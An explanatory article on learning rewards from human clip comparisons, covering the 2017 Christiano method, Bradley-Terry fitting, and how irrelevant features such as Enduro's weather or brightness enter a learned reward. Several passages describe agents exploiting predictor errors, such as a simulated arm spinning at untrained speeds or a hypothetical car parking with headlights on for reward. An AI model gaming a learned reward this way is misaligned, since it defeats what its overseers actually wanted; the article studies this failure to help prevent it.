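# Reward predictors trained on human comparisons and the problem of irrelevant environment features

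## How a reward predictor learns from comparisons

A reward predictor is a neural network that assigns a number to each moment of an agent's behaviour. People supply its training data by watching pairs of short clips and choosing the better one in each pair. A second learning process then trains the agent to maximise the total of these numbers. This method suits tasks that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a formula, such as a simulated robot's backflip. Its characteristic fault is that the predictor may also assign value to things in the clips that the person was not judging, such as the colour of the sky in a driving game, and the agent then acts on that value.

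In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the *agent* learns by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives an *observation* from its environment, such as an image of the screen or a list of positions and speeds, and responds with an *action*, such as a joystick move. An *episode* is one run from start to end, such as a whole game. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, now usually a neural network. Ordinarily, the environment also returns a *reward* after each step, a single number such as the points just scored, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the sum of these rewards.

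In Pong, the score can serve as the reward. For a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg, someone would have to write the reward as a function of the robot's sensor readings. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that a rough approximation of such a function often leads to behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted, so they learned the reward from people's choices instead.

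### The training loop

Researchers had trained agents from human ratings and rankings before 2017, but on smaller problems. The closest predecessors that Christiano and colleagues describe handled four degrees of freedom, relied on hand-coded features and had people judge whole runs. The 2017 system, a joint effort of OpenAI and DeepMind, worked on simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and on Atari games from screen images, and showed people clips of one to two seconds.

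Three processes run at the same time. The policy acts in the environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to maximise the sum of predicted rewards. A second process selects pairs of segments, which are short sequences of observations and actions, from the recorded behaviour and sends them to a person to compare. A third uses supervised learning to fit the predictor to all the choices collected so far, and the policy then trains on the updated predictor. Because the predicted reward changes while the policy is learning from it, Christiano and colleagues preferred policy-gradient methods, a family of algorithms that handles changing rewards comparatively well.

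On Atari, the loop started with 500 comparisons of behaviour from a policy with random weights. The predictor trained on comparisons for 200 passes before the policy began to learn, to lower the risk that an untrained predictor would push the policy into behaviour it could not recover from. Comparisons then kept arriving throughout training at a falling rate. The predictor learned from only the latest 3,000 labels, so that judgements about the agent's current behaviour carried enough weight.

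The people who compared the clips were mostly contractors. They read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, and for Atari they first played the game for five minutes. They were told to pick the clip in which better things happened and to judge only what they saw in the clips. They could also mark a tie or click "can't tell", in which case the system dropped the pair. Each answer took three to five seconds on average, so an experiment used between half an hour and five hours of human time.

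To test how well this worked, Christiano and colleagues mostly used tasks that already had a reward, and hid it from the agent. This hidden reward is the *true reward*, which the human judgements depend on, or should depend on. With 700 human labels, agents came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. Atari was harder. With 5,500 human labels, agents learned a good deal on most of the seven games but never got past the first level of Qbert. An agent also learned to do backflips, a task with no existing reward, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour to make.

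### From choices to numbers

A person's choice says which of two clips is better. The policy needs a number at every step. The bridge between them is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for estimating scores from paired comparisons. Write R(A) for the sum of the predicted rewards over all steps of segment A, and R(B) for the same sum over segment B. The predicted probability that the person prefers A is

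P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

Suppose the sums are 3 and 1. Then exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(1) about 2.7, and the probability is 20.1 / 22.8, or 0.88. Sums of 103 and 101 would give the same 0.88, because only the difference counts. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the odds of a win.

Training adjusts the network's weights to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to what the person actually chose:

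loss = −Σ ( μ(A) · log P(A over B) + μ(B) · log P(B over A) ).

The loss is a sum over all comparisons. The label μ(A) is 1 if the person chose A and 0 if the person chose B; for a tie, μ(A) and μ(B) are both one half. In the example, choosing A adds −log 0.88, or about 0.13, to the loss, while choosing B adds about 2.13. The slope of the loss with respect to R(A) is −0.12 if the person chooses A and +0.88 if the person chooses B, so the surprising choice, B, produces a correction to the reward sums about seven times as large.

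People also make mistakes, even when the better clip is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the answer is random, which lowers the 0.88 in the example to 0.84 and caps every prediction at 0.95. They also trained several predictors, three in most experiments, on different random samples of the comparisons and averaged their outputs.

The formula does not determine how a segment's total divides among its steps. A total of 3 may come from 25 steps worth 0.12 each or from a single step worth 3. One comparison cannot distinguish these cases, because the loss pushes the output at every step of a segment equally hard. Only the pattern across many comparisons can show which steps carry the value. The policy nevertheless trains on the individual steps. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, regard this mismatch as a serious flaw of the standard method,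 since step-by-step estimates from a model fitted to whole segments can be unreliable. They propose updating the policy on segments instead.

Comparisons also leave the zero point of the reward undetermined. Adding the same constant to the predicted reward of every step raises both segments' totals equally, so no comparison can reveal it. The units can also be chosen for convenience, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Christiano and colleagues therefore normalised the predictions before passing them to the policy, shifting them to an average of zero and rescaling them to a constant standard deviation, 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. If the raw predictions average 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a raw value of 3.0 is two standard deviations above average and reaches the Atari policy as 0.10. An average moment reaches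 it as zero, however good average play has become. They normalised each predictor in the ensemble separately before averaging the results.

### What the predictor receives

On Atari, the input at each step is a stack of four successive 84-by-84-pixel game images, or 28,224 values. Four convolutional layers (banks of small filters that slide across the image) and a layer of 64 units reduce these to a single number. A segment lasts 25 steps, or 1.7 seconds. Each comparison involves two segments, so one label covers fifty stacks.

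These data don't mark which pixels matter. A contractor judging Pong had read that the aim is to get the ball past the orange paddle on the left, but the network receives only the images and the contractor's choice. It has to learn from a few thousand choices that the ball's position predicts them, and it will also use anything else on the screen that predicts them.

Christiano and colleagues removed some pixels by hand. Atari games display the score, and a network could simply recover the reward from it, so the researchers blacked out the score area in all seven games. They also blanked the enemy ship count in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro, a racing game in which background changes later disrupted one of their agents. They left the rest of the image unchanged.

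### The same method on a drone

Robotics researchers still build on the 2017 method. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) treats it as foundational, and *PrefO2O* (2026) uses the same summed rewards, Bradley-Terry probability and cross-entropy loss.

In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) at the University of Zurich taught a quadrotor to fly continuous vertical loops. One person compared pairs of 1.25-second simulator clips and gave usable labels for 1,000 of 1,064 pairs. Labelling and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The finished policy then flew the loops on a real 220-gram drone with no further training.

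Merk and colleagues keep the 2017 loop but replace the Bradley-Terry expression. Their formula divides the difference between the two sums by a measure of how much an ensemble of five predictors disagrees, so greater disagreement moves the predicted probability closer to one half. In simulation, with labels computed from a hand-written reward, this version reached 88.4% of the score of a policy trained directly on that reward, compared with 55.2% for a standard preference method. The size of the gain is uncertain because each method had only three runs and results varied widely between runs.

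The paper justifies using comparisons by noting that the hand-written reward agreed with the human judge on only 60.7% of pairs, excluding ties, even though the judge had written it. Because there was only one judge, this shows how hard one expert found it to put a preference into a formula, but it is little evidence about people in general.

The drone's predictor has a far smaller input than the Atari one. It takes 19 numbers for position, velocity, orientation, rotation rates and the previous action, plus four for the current action. Merk and colleagues note that someone watching a clip sees the shape of the path but cannot perceive rotation rates directly. But the network receives those rates at every step and can use them if they happen to correlate with the person's choices.

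### Relevant and irrelevant features

A feature is any property of the observation, such as a single number in a list or the position of a car in an image. A feature is *relevant* if the true reward depends on it and *irrelevant* if it does not. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) calls relevant features "causal features", written x, and irrelevant ones "nuisance variables", written z. The true reward is a function r(x), while the predictor is a function of both, r̂(x, z). If z changes while x stays fixed, the true reward does not change, but the prediction may. In the training data, z can be correlated with x because the two share a cause or because of how the clips were collected.

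In Reacher, one of the test tasks, a simulated arm should touch a target. The true reward depends on the distance between the arm's tip and the target, and on how forceful the action is. The observation also includes joint angles and joint speeds, which are irrelevant to the reward. The policy may well need them, since an arm is hard to steer without knowing how it is bent, even if the reward predictor would be better off without them.

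Relevant and irrelevant features are harder to separate in images because a feature rarely occupies a fixed set of pixels. The ball in Pong crosses most of the screen, so a pixel that matters at one moment is background at the next.

Relevance also depends on the task. *Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a person who opens a curtain to let in as much sunlight as possible. The paper also distinguishes what the person's actions can influence from what they cannot.

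| | Affects the sunlight in the room (relevant) | Does not affect it (irrelevant) |
|---|---|---|
| The person can influence it | the curtain | a bird nearby, which flies off when the curtain opens |
| The person cannot influence it | the weather outside | a plane crossing the sky |

Weather is relevant here, although it might be only background in a driving game. Wang and colleagues argue that the person can still ignore it when deciding what to do, because opening the curtain is the best plan on any day. But some features outside the agent's control do determine the best action, as a traffic light does for a driver. Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, uses the same two-way division and focuses on features of this kind.

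Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, precisely define which features an agent cannot influence. A part of the environment's state is *exogenous* if its next value depends only on its current value, not on the agent's action or the rest of the state. They also prove a result that applies directly to faulty predictors. If the reward is the sum of two terms and one depends only on exogenous features, that term does not change which policy is best, because every policy collects the same amount of it on average. The term does add noise, so learning may take many more trials.

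The theorem implies that a reward predictor that adds a fixed bonus whenever a plane is in the sky gives the agent no reason to behave differently. But the theorem applies only when the bonus is added to the rest of the reward, and the Bradley-Terry loss does not force a neural network to learn such a sum. The network may rate an open curtain highly when a plane is passing and poorly when the sky is empty, which changes the best policy under the predicted reward. An irrelevant feature that the agent can influence is even more dangerous. If the predictor assigns higher reward when birds are in flight, the agent can earn predicted reward by scaring birds while the curtain stays shut.

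## Weather changes in the Atari game Enduro

Enduro is an Atari 2600 racing game in which the player overtakes other cars while the scene changes between day, night, snow and fog. Like the plane crossing the sky in the curtain example, these changes happen regardless of what the player does. In 2017 an agent trained on human comparisons learned to drive level with other cars for long stretches, but it had trouble when the scenery changed. The cause could be its reward predictor or its policy.

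### The rules and the scenery

According to the game's manual (Activision, 1983), the player must pass 200 cars on the first day and 300 on each day after that. A counter on the instrument panel drops by one each time the player passes a car. If the player has not met the quota by daybreak, the game ends. A player who collides with another car loses places but stays in the race; on the first day, each crash loses four or five places, according to Old School Gamer Magazine. Researchers run the game in an emulator, where an agent chooses among nine joystick actions and earns one point for each car it overtakes, according to the Farama Foundation's documentation page, *Enduro*.

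Players can judge how much of the day is left from the lighting and scenery. Old School Gamer Magazine describes bright sun, then sunset, night and a midnight fog. Neither the manual nor the emulator's documentation lists the full order of scenes, but Activision advises players to learn the timing of the weather and lighting, which implies that it is predictable.

On ice, the car responds less to steering. Fog hides the cars ahead until they are close, and at night the player can see only their tail lights. The game's score still depends only on overtaking, so the weather is irrelevant to the reward, but the policy has to steer differently on ice. The reward predictor must recognise the same event, one car passing another, from whole cars by day and from tail lights at night.

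### Two Enduro agents

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on two versions of the task. In the standard version, contractors favoured clips in which the agent passed many cars and was not passed itself. They compared the result with an agent trained on the game's real score using A3C, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. A3C did poorly because an agent that starts by driving randomly hardly ever overtakes another car, so it has almost no points to learn from. Synthetic labels, which a program computes from the score, had a similar weakness because two clips with no points count as a tie.

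People tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, even before it earned a point. The agent trained on their 5,500 labels beat A3C and did about as well as DQN, an earlier deep reinforcement learning algorithm. The rewards for partial progress plausibly explain the agent's success, though the result comes from a single run.

In the second version, which the instructions call "even mode", the agent had a goal that the game does not score. It was supposed to neither pass other cars nor let them pass, though an empty road was also acceptable. This time the researchers made the comparisons themselves, about 1,300 in total, and the agent trained on 4 million frames of the game. It learned to stay almost exactly level with other moving cars for a substantial part of the episode, "although it gets confused by changes in background". That remark and a video are the only evidence they published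 about the problem. They did not report a score for level driving, results by scene, or what the car did when the background changed.

In Enduro, an agent that stays level with the traffic cannot pass the 200 cars required on the first day, so its game ends at daybreak and starts again. By late in training it has seen the first day's scenes many times, so the trouble isn't simply that the agent is meeting snow or darkness for the first time.

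Weather might matter only for level driving, although the standard agent's success is not enough to show this. Driving fast helps with overtaking in every scene, so a predictor that mostly rewards speed would still be useful. For level driving, the predictor has to find the other cars and judge their speed relative to the agent's, and the researchers had blanked the speedometer. *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (2018) offers some support for this explanation, using a different method that learns a reward from a skilled player's demonstrations. On Enduro, its policies seemed to learn to accelerate and stay on the road, but not to avoid other cars. They scored far below the expert, who scored more than 400. The paper lists the changing colours of the background and the cars as visual distractions, but the experiment did not separate their effect from the game's other difficulties.

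The two 2017 agents also differed in too many other ways for a clean comparison. The standard agent had about four times as many labels, and the usual Atari run lasted 50 million time steps, more than ten times as long as the level-driving run. If the researchers used their usual schedule for the level-driving agent, about 500 of its 1,300 comparisons showed random driving from before training began, leaving about 800 to cover competent driving in every kind of weather. The standard agent may also have had trouble at night, which an average score over whole games would not reveal.

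### Rahtz's shortened game

Matthew Rahtz's reproduction of the 2017 method uses a modified Enduro for the task of driving level with other cars. A time limit ends each game before the weather changes, so every clip the person compares and every frame the policy trains on has the same kind of scenery.

With this version, Rahtz trained an agent to stay alongside other cars in about two and a half hours on an eight-core machine with a graphics processor. He spent the first hour collecting 500 preferences about random driving. The predictor trained on these for half an hour, and the policy then trained for an hour while he continued to label clips. He published a video of the result but no score.

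The changing scenery was the suspected cause of the confusion, and the time limit was the remedy because it kept that change out of the game. Time limits can cause their own problems in reward learning, but neither project reported one in Enduro.

It is hard to tell how much the limit helped, because Rahtz reported no matching run on the full-length game. He also simplified the method by using one predictor instead of an ensemble, choosing clips at random and asking for comparisons at a constant rate. Single runs are also weak evidence. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Rahtz (2018) describes returning to a much simpler task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, and running three copies with settings that had already worked. Only one succeeded.

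The shortened game is also an easier task. Its agent never trains on ice or in the dark, so its success is weak evidence that it could drive in those conditions. Rahtz also noticed that his comparisons covered almost every position the cars could take on the track, so he could not tell whether the predictor had learned a general rule or memorised examples. With several kinds of weather, the same number of comparisons would have to cover each position in several appearances, which would make memorising harder.

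### Predictor or policy

Rahtz explained his time limit by writing that, according to the 2017 paper, changes in the weather can confuse the reward predictor. But Christiano and colleagues had written that the agent gets confused, by which they may have meant the whole system or only the policy. Their architecture does not show which they meant, because the policy and the predictor receive the same images.

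A policy can fail this way without a learned reward. *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (2020) describes a car-racing agent that trained on a track surrounded by green grass and failed when YouTube videos replaced the grass. In one case it stopped to face a cat in the video. That agent had not been trained on the videos, whereas the Enduro agent had driven through its scenes repeatedly. A second experiment, closer to Enduro, shows that training with a distraction does not always teach an agent to ignore it. The researchers trained an agent from scratch against a background of random noise, and its attention module, which selects the image patches the agent uses, picked only noise and never the road.

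Atari agents trained on the game's own score also do worse when the game is altered. *HackAtari* (2024) compares scores on original and altered games. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, agents trained on the original game scored 31.4 on it but 20.4 on one altered version. Agents trained on that altered version scored 29.1 on it, so the alteration had not made the game much harder. Human players scored about the same on both versions.

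The fault could just as plausibly lie in the predictor. If weather correlated with the researchers' choices, the predictor could have learned to use it. Even if it gave weather no value, it could have failed to recognise cars from their tail lights. Good accuracy on comparisons would not rule out a fault in the predictor. Rahtz spent a couple of months on training runs that failed because of errors in normalising pixels and rewards, while the predictor's accuracy looked fine. Later he corrected a mistake in how he had implemented dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The correction stopped the policy from learning, although the predictor's accuracy looked exactly the same.

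Both explanations could be true, because the networks train together. If the predictor gives poor rewards at night, the policy won't learn to stay level with other cars at night. The people comparing clips then see few good examples of night driving, so their comparisons do little to correct the predictor. The weather may also have made the task harder in a way neither network could overcome, because fog leaves less time to react and ice makes steering less precise.

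### Separating the two explanations

An experiment could separate these possibilities by testing each network without the other, starting with the predictor. The experimenter freezes the predictor's weights and records short clips of the car driving level with other cars, overtaking them and being overtaken. The experimenter then redraws each clip in every kind of weather, with the cars in identical positions. Replaying the same joystick actions would not keep the positions identical, because the car would take a different path on ice. The predictor scores every version, and any difference in score between two versions of the same clip must come from the scenery.

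A change in the predictor's average score can be harmless if, within each scene, the predictor still scores driving level with other cars above other driving. The invented scores below show why.

| Scene | Score for level driving | Score for overtaking | What the policy would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 3 | 1 | to stay level |
| Snow | 2 | 0 | to stay level |
| Night | 1 | 1 | no preference |
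| Fog | 0 | 1 | to overtake |

In the snow, both scores are one point lower than by day. The driver can't influence the weather, so the best policy stays the same, according to the result of Dietterich and colleagues. The rows for night and fog would be evidence against the predictor, because the advantage of level driving disappears or reverses in those conditions.

Next, the experimenter trains a new policy without a predictor. The original game has no score for driving level with other cars, so the experimenter has to write one, for example a penalty of one point whenever the agent passes a car or a car passes it. The new policy should have the same network, images and amount of training as the policy trained with the predictor. The experimenter then runs it through all the scenes and counts how often it stays level in each. If it also fails to stay level when the scenery changes, a faulty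 predictor isn't needed to explain the 2017 result.

A low count in fog could mean only that driving in fog is hard. To check this, the experimenter can train a separate policy for each kind of weather and use its results as a measure of what is achievable there. If the policy trained only in fog stays level with other cars and the general policy does not, the general policy has trouble with changing scenery. If both fail, driving in fog may be too difficult for this network and amount of training.

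This would have been laborious with the original game, whose program is closed and hard to modify. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds Enduro and more than forty other Atari games in code that researchers can edit. Its version of Enduro has switches that hold the scene at dawn, day, snow, sunset, night or fog. The program also gives direct access to the cars' positions and draws each image from them, which should make it possible to redraw a clip in other weather and to compute the penalty for passing. An agent can train on 100 million steps from images in under an hour on a single graphics processor, so training the extra policies would take little time.

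The 2017 networks would be of little use there. Delfosse and colleagues caution that policies do not transfer directly between independently written versions of a game, because small details of the implementation differ. An experimenter would have to collect new comparisons, which takes about an hour for 1,300, and check that the confusion appears again before going further.

The fix depends on whether the problem lies in the predictor or the policy. If the predictor fails to track the cars at night, more comparisons of night driving or a change to its inputs might help. If the policy trained on the hand-written penalty fails in the same way, those changes would not fix the problem, and the policy would need more training in the dark or a better network.

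## How an irrelevant feature enters the learned reward

A reward predictor can learn to score daylight highly even when the people comparing clips judge only the driving. A model with two weights is enough to show how. Take the standard Enduro task, overtaking, and replace the neural network with the formula

r̂ = w·x + v·z,

where x is the number of cars passed in a clip, z is the clip's brightness, and training adjusts the weights w and v. The true reward depends only on x, so v should be zero. The clips and numbers in the examples that follow are invented for illustration. A real predictor has many thousands of weights and receives pixels, with no ready-made count of cars.

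The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two clips' totals. Here that difference is w·Δx + v·Δz, where Δ means the difference between the clips. A comparison therefore provides information about v only when the two clips differ in brightness.

Tien and colleagues draw the general situation as a causal diagram. Arrows run from the relevant features to the true reward, and from the true reward to the person's choice. The person's bias and noise, written η, also affect the choice. Training fits the predictor to the choices, so the predictor will use z whenever z helps to predict them. Brightness can help because it correlates with x in the clips, or because it happens to correlate with the person's mistakes. A separate problem is that the choices give no guidance about brightness values that never occur in the training clips.

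### When the good clips are also the bright ones

Suppose every bright clip shows the agent passing two cars (x = 2, z = 4) and every dark clip shows it passing none (x = 0, z = 0). Something close to this could happen naturally, because driving is harder when only tail lights are visible. Every bright clip then differs from every dark one by the same amounts, 2 in x and 4 in z, so the data can determine only the sum 2w + 4v.

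Suppose training settles on weights for which 2w + 4v = 10. The correct weights, w = 5 and v = 0, satisfy this equation, but so do infinitely many others. Which ones the predictor learns depends on the training method. Christiano and colleagues used L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. The solution with the smallest penalty is w = 1 and v = 2, whose squares sum to 5, compared with 25 for the correct weights. Without the penalty, gradient descent starting from zero would reach the same ratio, because every comparison moves w and v in the proportion 2 to 4.

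| Clip | x | z | Score with w = 5, v = 0 | Score with w = 1, v = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, two cars passed | 2 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Dark, no cars passed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bright, no cars passed | 0 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Dark, two cars passed | 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 |

The two sets of weights disagree only on the two kinds of clip missing from the training data, so held-out comparisons of the kinds already in that data can't be used to tell the sets apart. With w = 1 and v = 2, an idle car in daylight scores four times as much as a car that overtakes twice in the dark.

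Brightness receives 8 of the 10 points partly because of its units. If the unit of brightness were ten times as large, the difference between bright and dark would be 0.4 instead of 4, and the smallest-weight solution would give brightness only about 0.4 of the 10 points. The weight v is therefore a poor measure of how much a feature matters. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) instead averages the square of the irrelevant features' contribution to the predicted difference over the comparisons. In the example, this average is 64 with the original units and about 0.15 with the larger ones.

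### Why a large background outweighs a small car

In an image, a feature's size on the screen has much the same effect as its units. For example, a linear predictor might have one weight for each pixel. Suppose 3,000 pixels of sky and roadside and 60 pixels of a car being overtaken each change by one unit between a bright clip and a dark one. If the two changes always occur together, the smallest-weight solution gives all these pixels the same weight, so the background accounts for 98% of the difference in reward. For the car to account for half, each of its pixels would have to change about seven times as much as a background pixel.

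This calculation assumes that the training data never separate the car from the background. With enough clips that do separate them, a linear model can find the right weights whatever the size of the features. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) reports that neural networks can favour the larger feature even with such clips. The paper distinguishes how reliably a feature predicts the label from the feature's availability, which is how easily a network can extract it.

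One experiment used images containing a circle and a square at random positions, with the colour of each shape carrying information about the correct class. The square's colour indicated the right class 90% of the time. When the circle was four times the size of the square, ResNet-18, a widely used image-recognition network, relied on the circle more than an optimal classifier would, even when the circle was less reliable. In tests on artificial data without images, linear models showed little of this bias. A single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it, and deeper networks showed more of it.

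Hermann and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that very wide two-layer networks have the bias if they use ReLU units, which output zero below a threshold and increase linearly above it, but not if they are linear. The 2017 reward predictor has five hidden layers with similar units, so the result plausibly applies to it. Overtaking should also be harder to extract than the colour of a square, because the network has to find a small object and compare its position across several frames.

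These experiments used classification of still images, though, rather than comparisons of video clips, and in all of them the larger feature was also predictive of the label. If a snowy landscape fills the screen but is unrelated to people's choices, training does not systematically push the predictor to use it, however easy it is to detect.

### Why more comparisons may not help

In the two-weight example, brightness and overtaking always changed together. Real data would contain more variety, but whether enough variety would drive v to zero depends on how people choose.

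Suppose that the clip with more overtaking is always one unit brighter, and that it shows one more car being overtaken in half the pairs and three more in the other half. If people choose it 90% of the time when the difference is one car and 99.9% of the time when it is three, their choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula with a reward of about 2.2 per car. With enough comparisons, the predictor will then learn the correct weights, w = 2.2 for overtaking and v = 0 for brightness, even though the two features are correlated.

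Now suppose that people choose the better clip 90% of the time whether it leads by one car or three. To match these choices, the predictor needs w + v = 2.2 and 3w + v = 2.2, so w = 0 and v = 2.2. It gives overtaking no value, and more comparisons of the same kind will lead to the same error. If the predictor gave weight to the car count, it would predict that people choose more reliably when the lead is larger, which they don't. The difference in brightness is constant, so it matches their constant error rate.

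A constant error rate is realistic enough that Christiano and colleagues included one in their formula, which assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time. This reduces the mismatch if the real rate is close to 10%.

A more general analysis comes from Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. They study direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward predictor. For the linear models in their theory, it reduces to the same kind of fit as the two-weight example. Write Δ for the preferred clip minus the rejected one. With one relevant and one irrelevant feature, and their scaling constant set to 1, their approximate solution satisfies

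mean(Δx²)·w + mean(Δx·Δz)·v = 2·mean(Δx)

mean(Δx·Δz)·w + mean(Δz²)·v = 2·mean(Δz).

Brightness can gain weight in two ways. If the preferred clips are brighter on average, mean(Δz) is not zero, and v starts to grow at the first training step. If differences in brightness go together with differences in overtaking, mean(Δx·Δz) is not zero, and v takes on some of the weight that belongs to overtaking. These averages are properties of the source of the comparisons, so they do not shrink as the number of comparisons grows. Moya and colleagues conclude that more data from the same source will not remove the reliance on brightness.

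The equations are accurate only when every predicted difference is much smaller than 1, so each choice is nearly a coin toss. Outside that range they can be badly wrong. For the people who choose correctly 90% and 99.9% of the time, they give v = 1.4, although an exact fit gives zero. The theorem also holds only "generically", with exceptions because the two effects can cancel. The conclusion about more data is therefore safest where people's choices depart from the formula, as with the constant error rate.

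Some support comes from simulated robot tasks in which irrelevant features were correlated with the preferred behaviour. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), standard predictors improved only slightly with more comparisons and soon stopped improving. The paper attributes this to the extra comparisons reinforcing the predictors' reliance on the irrelevant features.

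### Fitting people's mistakes

Brightness can also gain weight by chance, without any lasting connection with overtaking. Suppose only eight comparisons pair a bright clip with a dark one, none of these clips shows any overtaking, and the person picks at random instead of marking a tie. There is a 29% chance that at least six of the eight choices will favour the same brightness. If six favour the bright clip, the best fit sets 4v to the natural logarithm of 6/2, or 1.1, so v is about 0.27. With 800 comparisons, a typical chance imbalance would change 4v by only about 0.07.

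The risk grows with the number of features. If ten unrelated features each varied independently across the eight pairs, there would be a 97% chance that at least one of them lined up with six or more of the choices. An Atari reward predictor receives 28,224 pixel values at each step, and the level-driving agent had about 1,300 comparisons. A linear model with one weight per pixel value could usually reproduce all 1,300 labels exactly, including the wrong ones.

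Christiano and colleagues guarded against this with L2 regularisation and dropout. They held back about 37% of the comparisons from each predictor and adjusted the regularisation to keep the loss on these comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss, which deliberately allowed some overfitting.

When Tien and colleagues simulated a judge who sometimes errs, increasing the number of comparisons from 7,140 to 52,326 appeared to make the resulting policy worse, although the share of wrong labels stayed just under 3%. This harm remains unexplained by these experiments, since more labels should average out mistakes that are only random. They also found a large loss in performance when label noise and irrelevant features occurred together, which fits the idea that a network can use irrelevant features to fit the mistakes.

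A contractor's mistakes may also depend on the irrelevant feature. In a night clip from Enduro, they may miss an overtake that would be obvious by day. Dark clips then lose comparisons that they should win, and a predictor that rewards brightness fits the labels better than one that ignores it. More labels from the same contractor would contain the same error.

### Brightness values that never appear in training

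If every clip has the same brightness, Δz is always zero and no comparison can change v. In the linear model, v keeps its initial value, or shrinks to zero with an L2 penalty. A neural network has no separate weight for brightness that the penalty could remove, because the same internal units respond to many features.

Suppose that every training clip has brightness 4, and that one unit in the network combines overtaking and brightness to give the reward

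r̂ = 5·max(0, x + z − 4).

At brightness 4 this formula equals 5x, so it values each overtaken car correctly and makes no errors on the training clips. In the dark, where z = 0, passing two cars earns nothing. In a scene with brightness 8, such as bright snow, an idle car earns 20. The formula 5x would have fitted the same clips equally well and worked in every scene, but the comparisons provide no basis for choosing between the two.

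None of the clips from Rahtz's shortened version of Enduro show snow or darkness, so the reward predictor was never trained on those scenes. This did no harm because the policy never reached them either. Randomising the weather would have put snow and darkness into the training data.

### When the error does no harm

A predictor that ranks clips wrongly may still rank policies correctly. With the earlier weights w = 1 and v = 2, if every episode has 50 bright clips and 50 dark clips whatever the agent does, brightness adds 2 × 4 × 50 = 400 points to every episode. A policy that passes 60 cars then scores 460 instead of 60, and a policy that passes 40 scores 440 instead of 40. The gap is 20 points either way, so the best policy is the same. The predictor still scores an idle car in daylight above a good driver at night, but the agent cannot change the time of day to gain those points.

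This is the theorem of Dietterich and colleagues applied to a faulty predictor. Their proof works backwards from the end of an episode. With one step left, the action cannot affect the weather's contribution, so the best action is the one that maximises the rest of the reward. The same holds at each earlier step, because the action cannot change the weather that follows. The proof also requires a fixed number of steps, because an agent that can prolong or shorten an episode can change how much of the weather's reward it collects.

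The weight on the relevant feature must also remain positive. In the example where people chose correctly 90% of the time regardless of the lead, w was zero. Every policy would receive the same expected reward, so training would not favor overtaking.

### When the error changes the best policy

As in the example of the curtain and the plane, a neural network may combine the two features instead of adding them. Consider the predictor

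r̂ = −x + 1.5·x·z.

This reward gives 10 to the bright clip with two cars passed and 0 to the dark clip with none, so it fits the original comparisons as well as the linear solutions do. It adds 5 points per overtaken car by day but subtracts 1 point per car at night, so an agent trained on it would learn to stop overtaking after dark.

A purely additive term also does harm if the agent can influence the feature, as with the birds near the curtain. Suppose the car had headlights that raised a clip's brightness from 0 to 4. With v = 2 and w = 1, switching them on would earn 8 points, as much as overtaking eight cars. An agent could then earn more reward by parking with its headlights on than by passing a few cars with them off.

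Even a small weight can cause problems. Suppose the irrelevant feature z has a weight v of 0.1 and ranges from 0 to 5 in the training clips. It then adds at most half a point to any clip, too little to make the predictor get many comparisons wrong. If the agent can push z to 200, the same weight adds 20 points. Tien and colleagues found such a case with Reacher, a simulated arm. Faster joint movement was weakly correlated with higher reward in the training data, and the predictor gave it a small positive weight. The trained policy spun the arm at speeds that were not in the predictor's training data.

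### How a harmless term slows learning

An additive weather term that leaves the best policy unchanged can still make that policy harder to find. Suppose the reward for driving has a standard deviation of 1 from step to step, and the weather term varies independently with a standard deviation of 4. Their sum has a standard deviation of √(1² + 4²), or about 4.12. If the system then rescales the sum to a standard deviation of 1, as Christiano and colleagues did for their robots, the standard deviation of the driving reward falls to 1/4.12, or about 0.24. With the standard deviation of 0.05 used for Atari, it falls to about 0.012.

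Rescaling does not change the ratio of driving reward to weather reward, but it changes the size of both relative to any reward that stays fixed. The 2017 Atari agents also received an entropy bonus, an extra reward for varying their actions, with a fixed coefficient of 0.01. When the driving reward shrinks to about a quarter of its normal size, this bonus counts about four times as much relative to driving, so the agent may steer more randomly than it otherwise would. Including the bonus can therefore change the ranking of policies, even though the ranking stays the same under the predicted reward alone.

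The weather also adds noise to the agent's estimate of how good its actions are. Dietterich and colleagues show that the number of trial runs sufficient to estimate a policy's value to a given precision is proportional to the variance of the total reward. If the proportions in the example also hold for whole episodes, the weather term multiplies both the variance and this number of runs by 17. Removing the term does not always help, because its variations can partly cancel those of the driving reward. But removal always reduces the variance if the term's standard deviation is more than twice that of the driving reward, and here it is four times as large.

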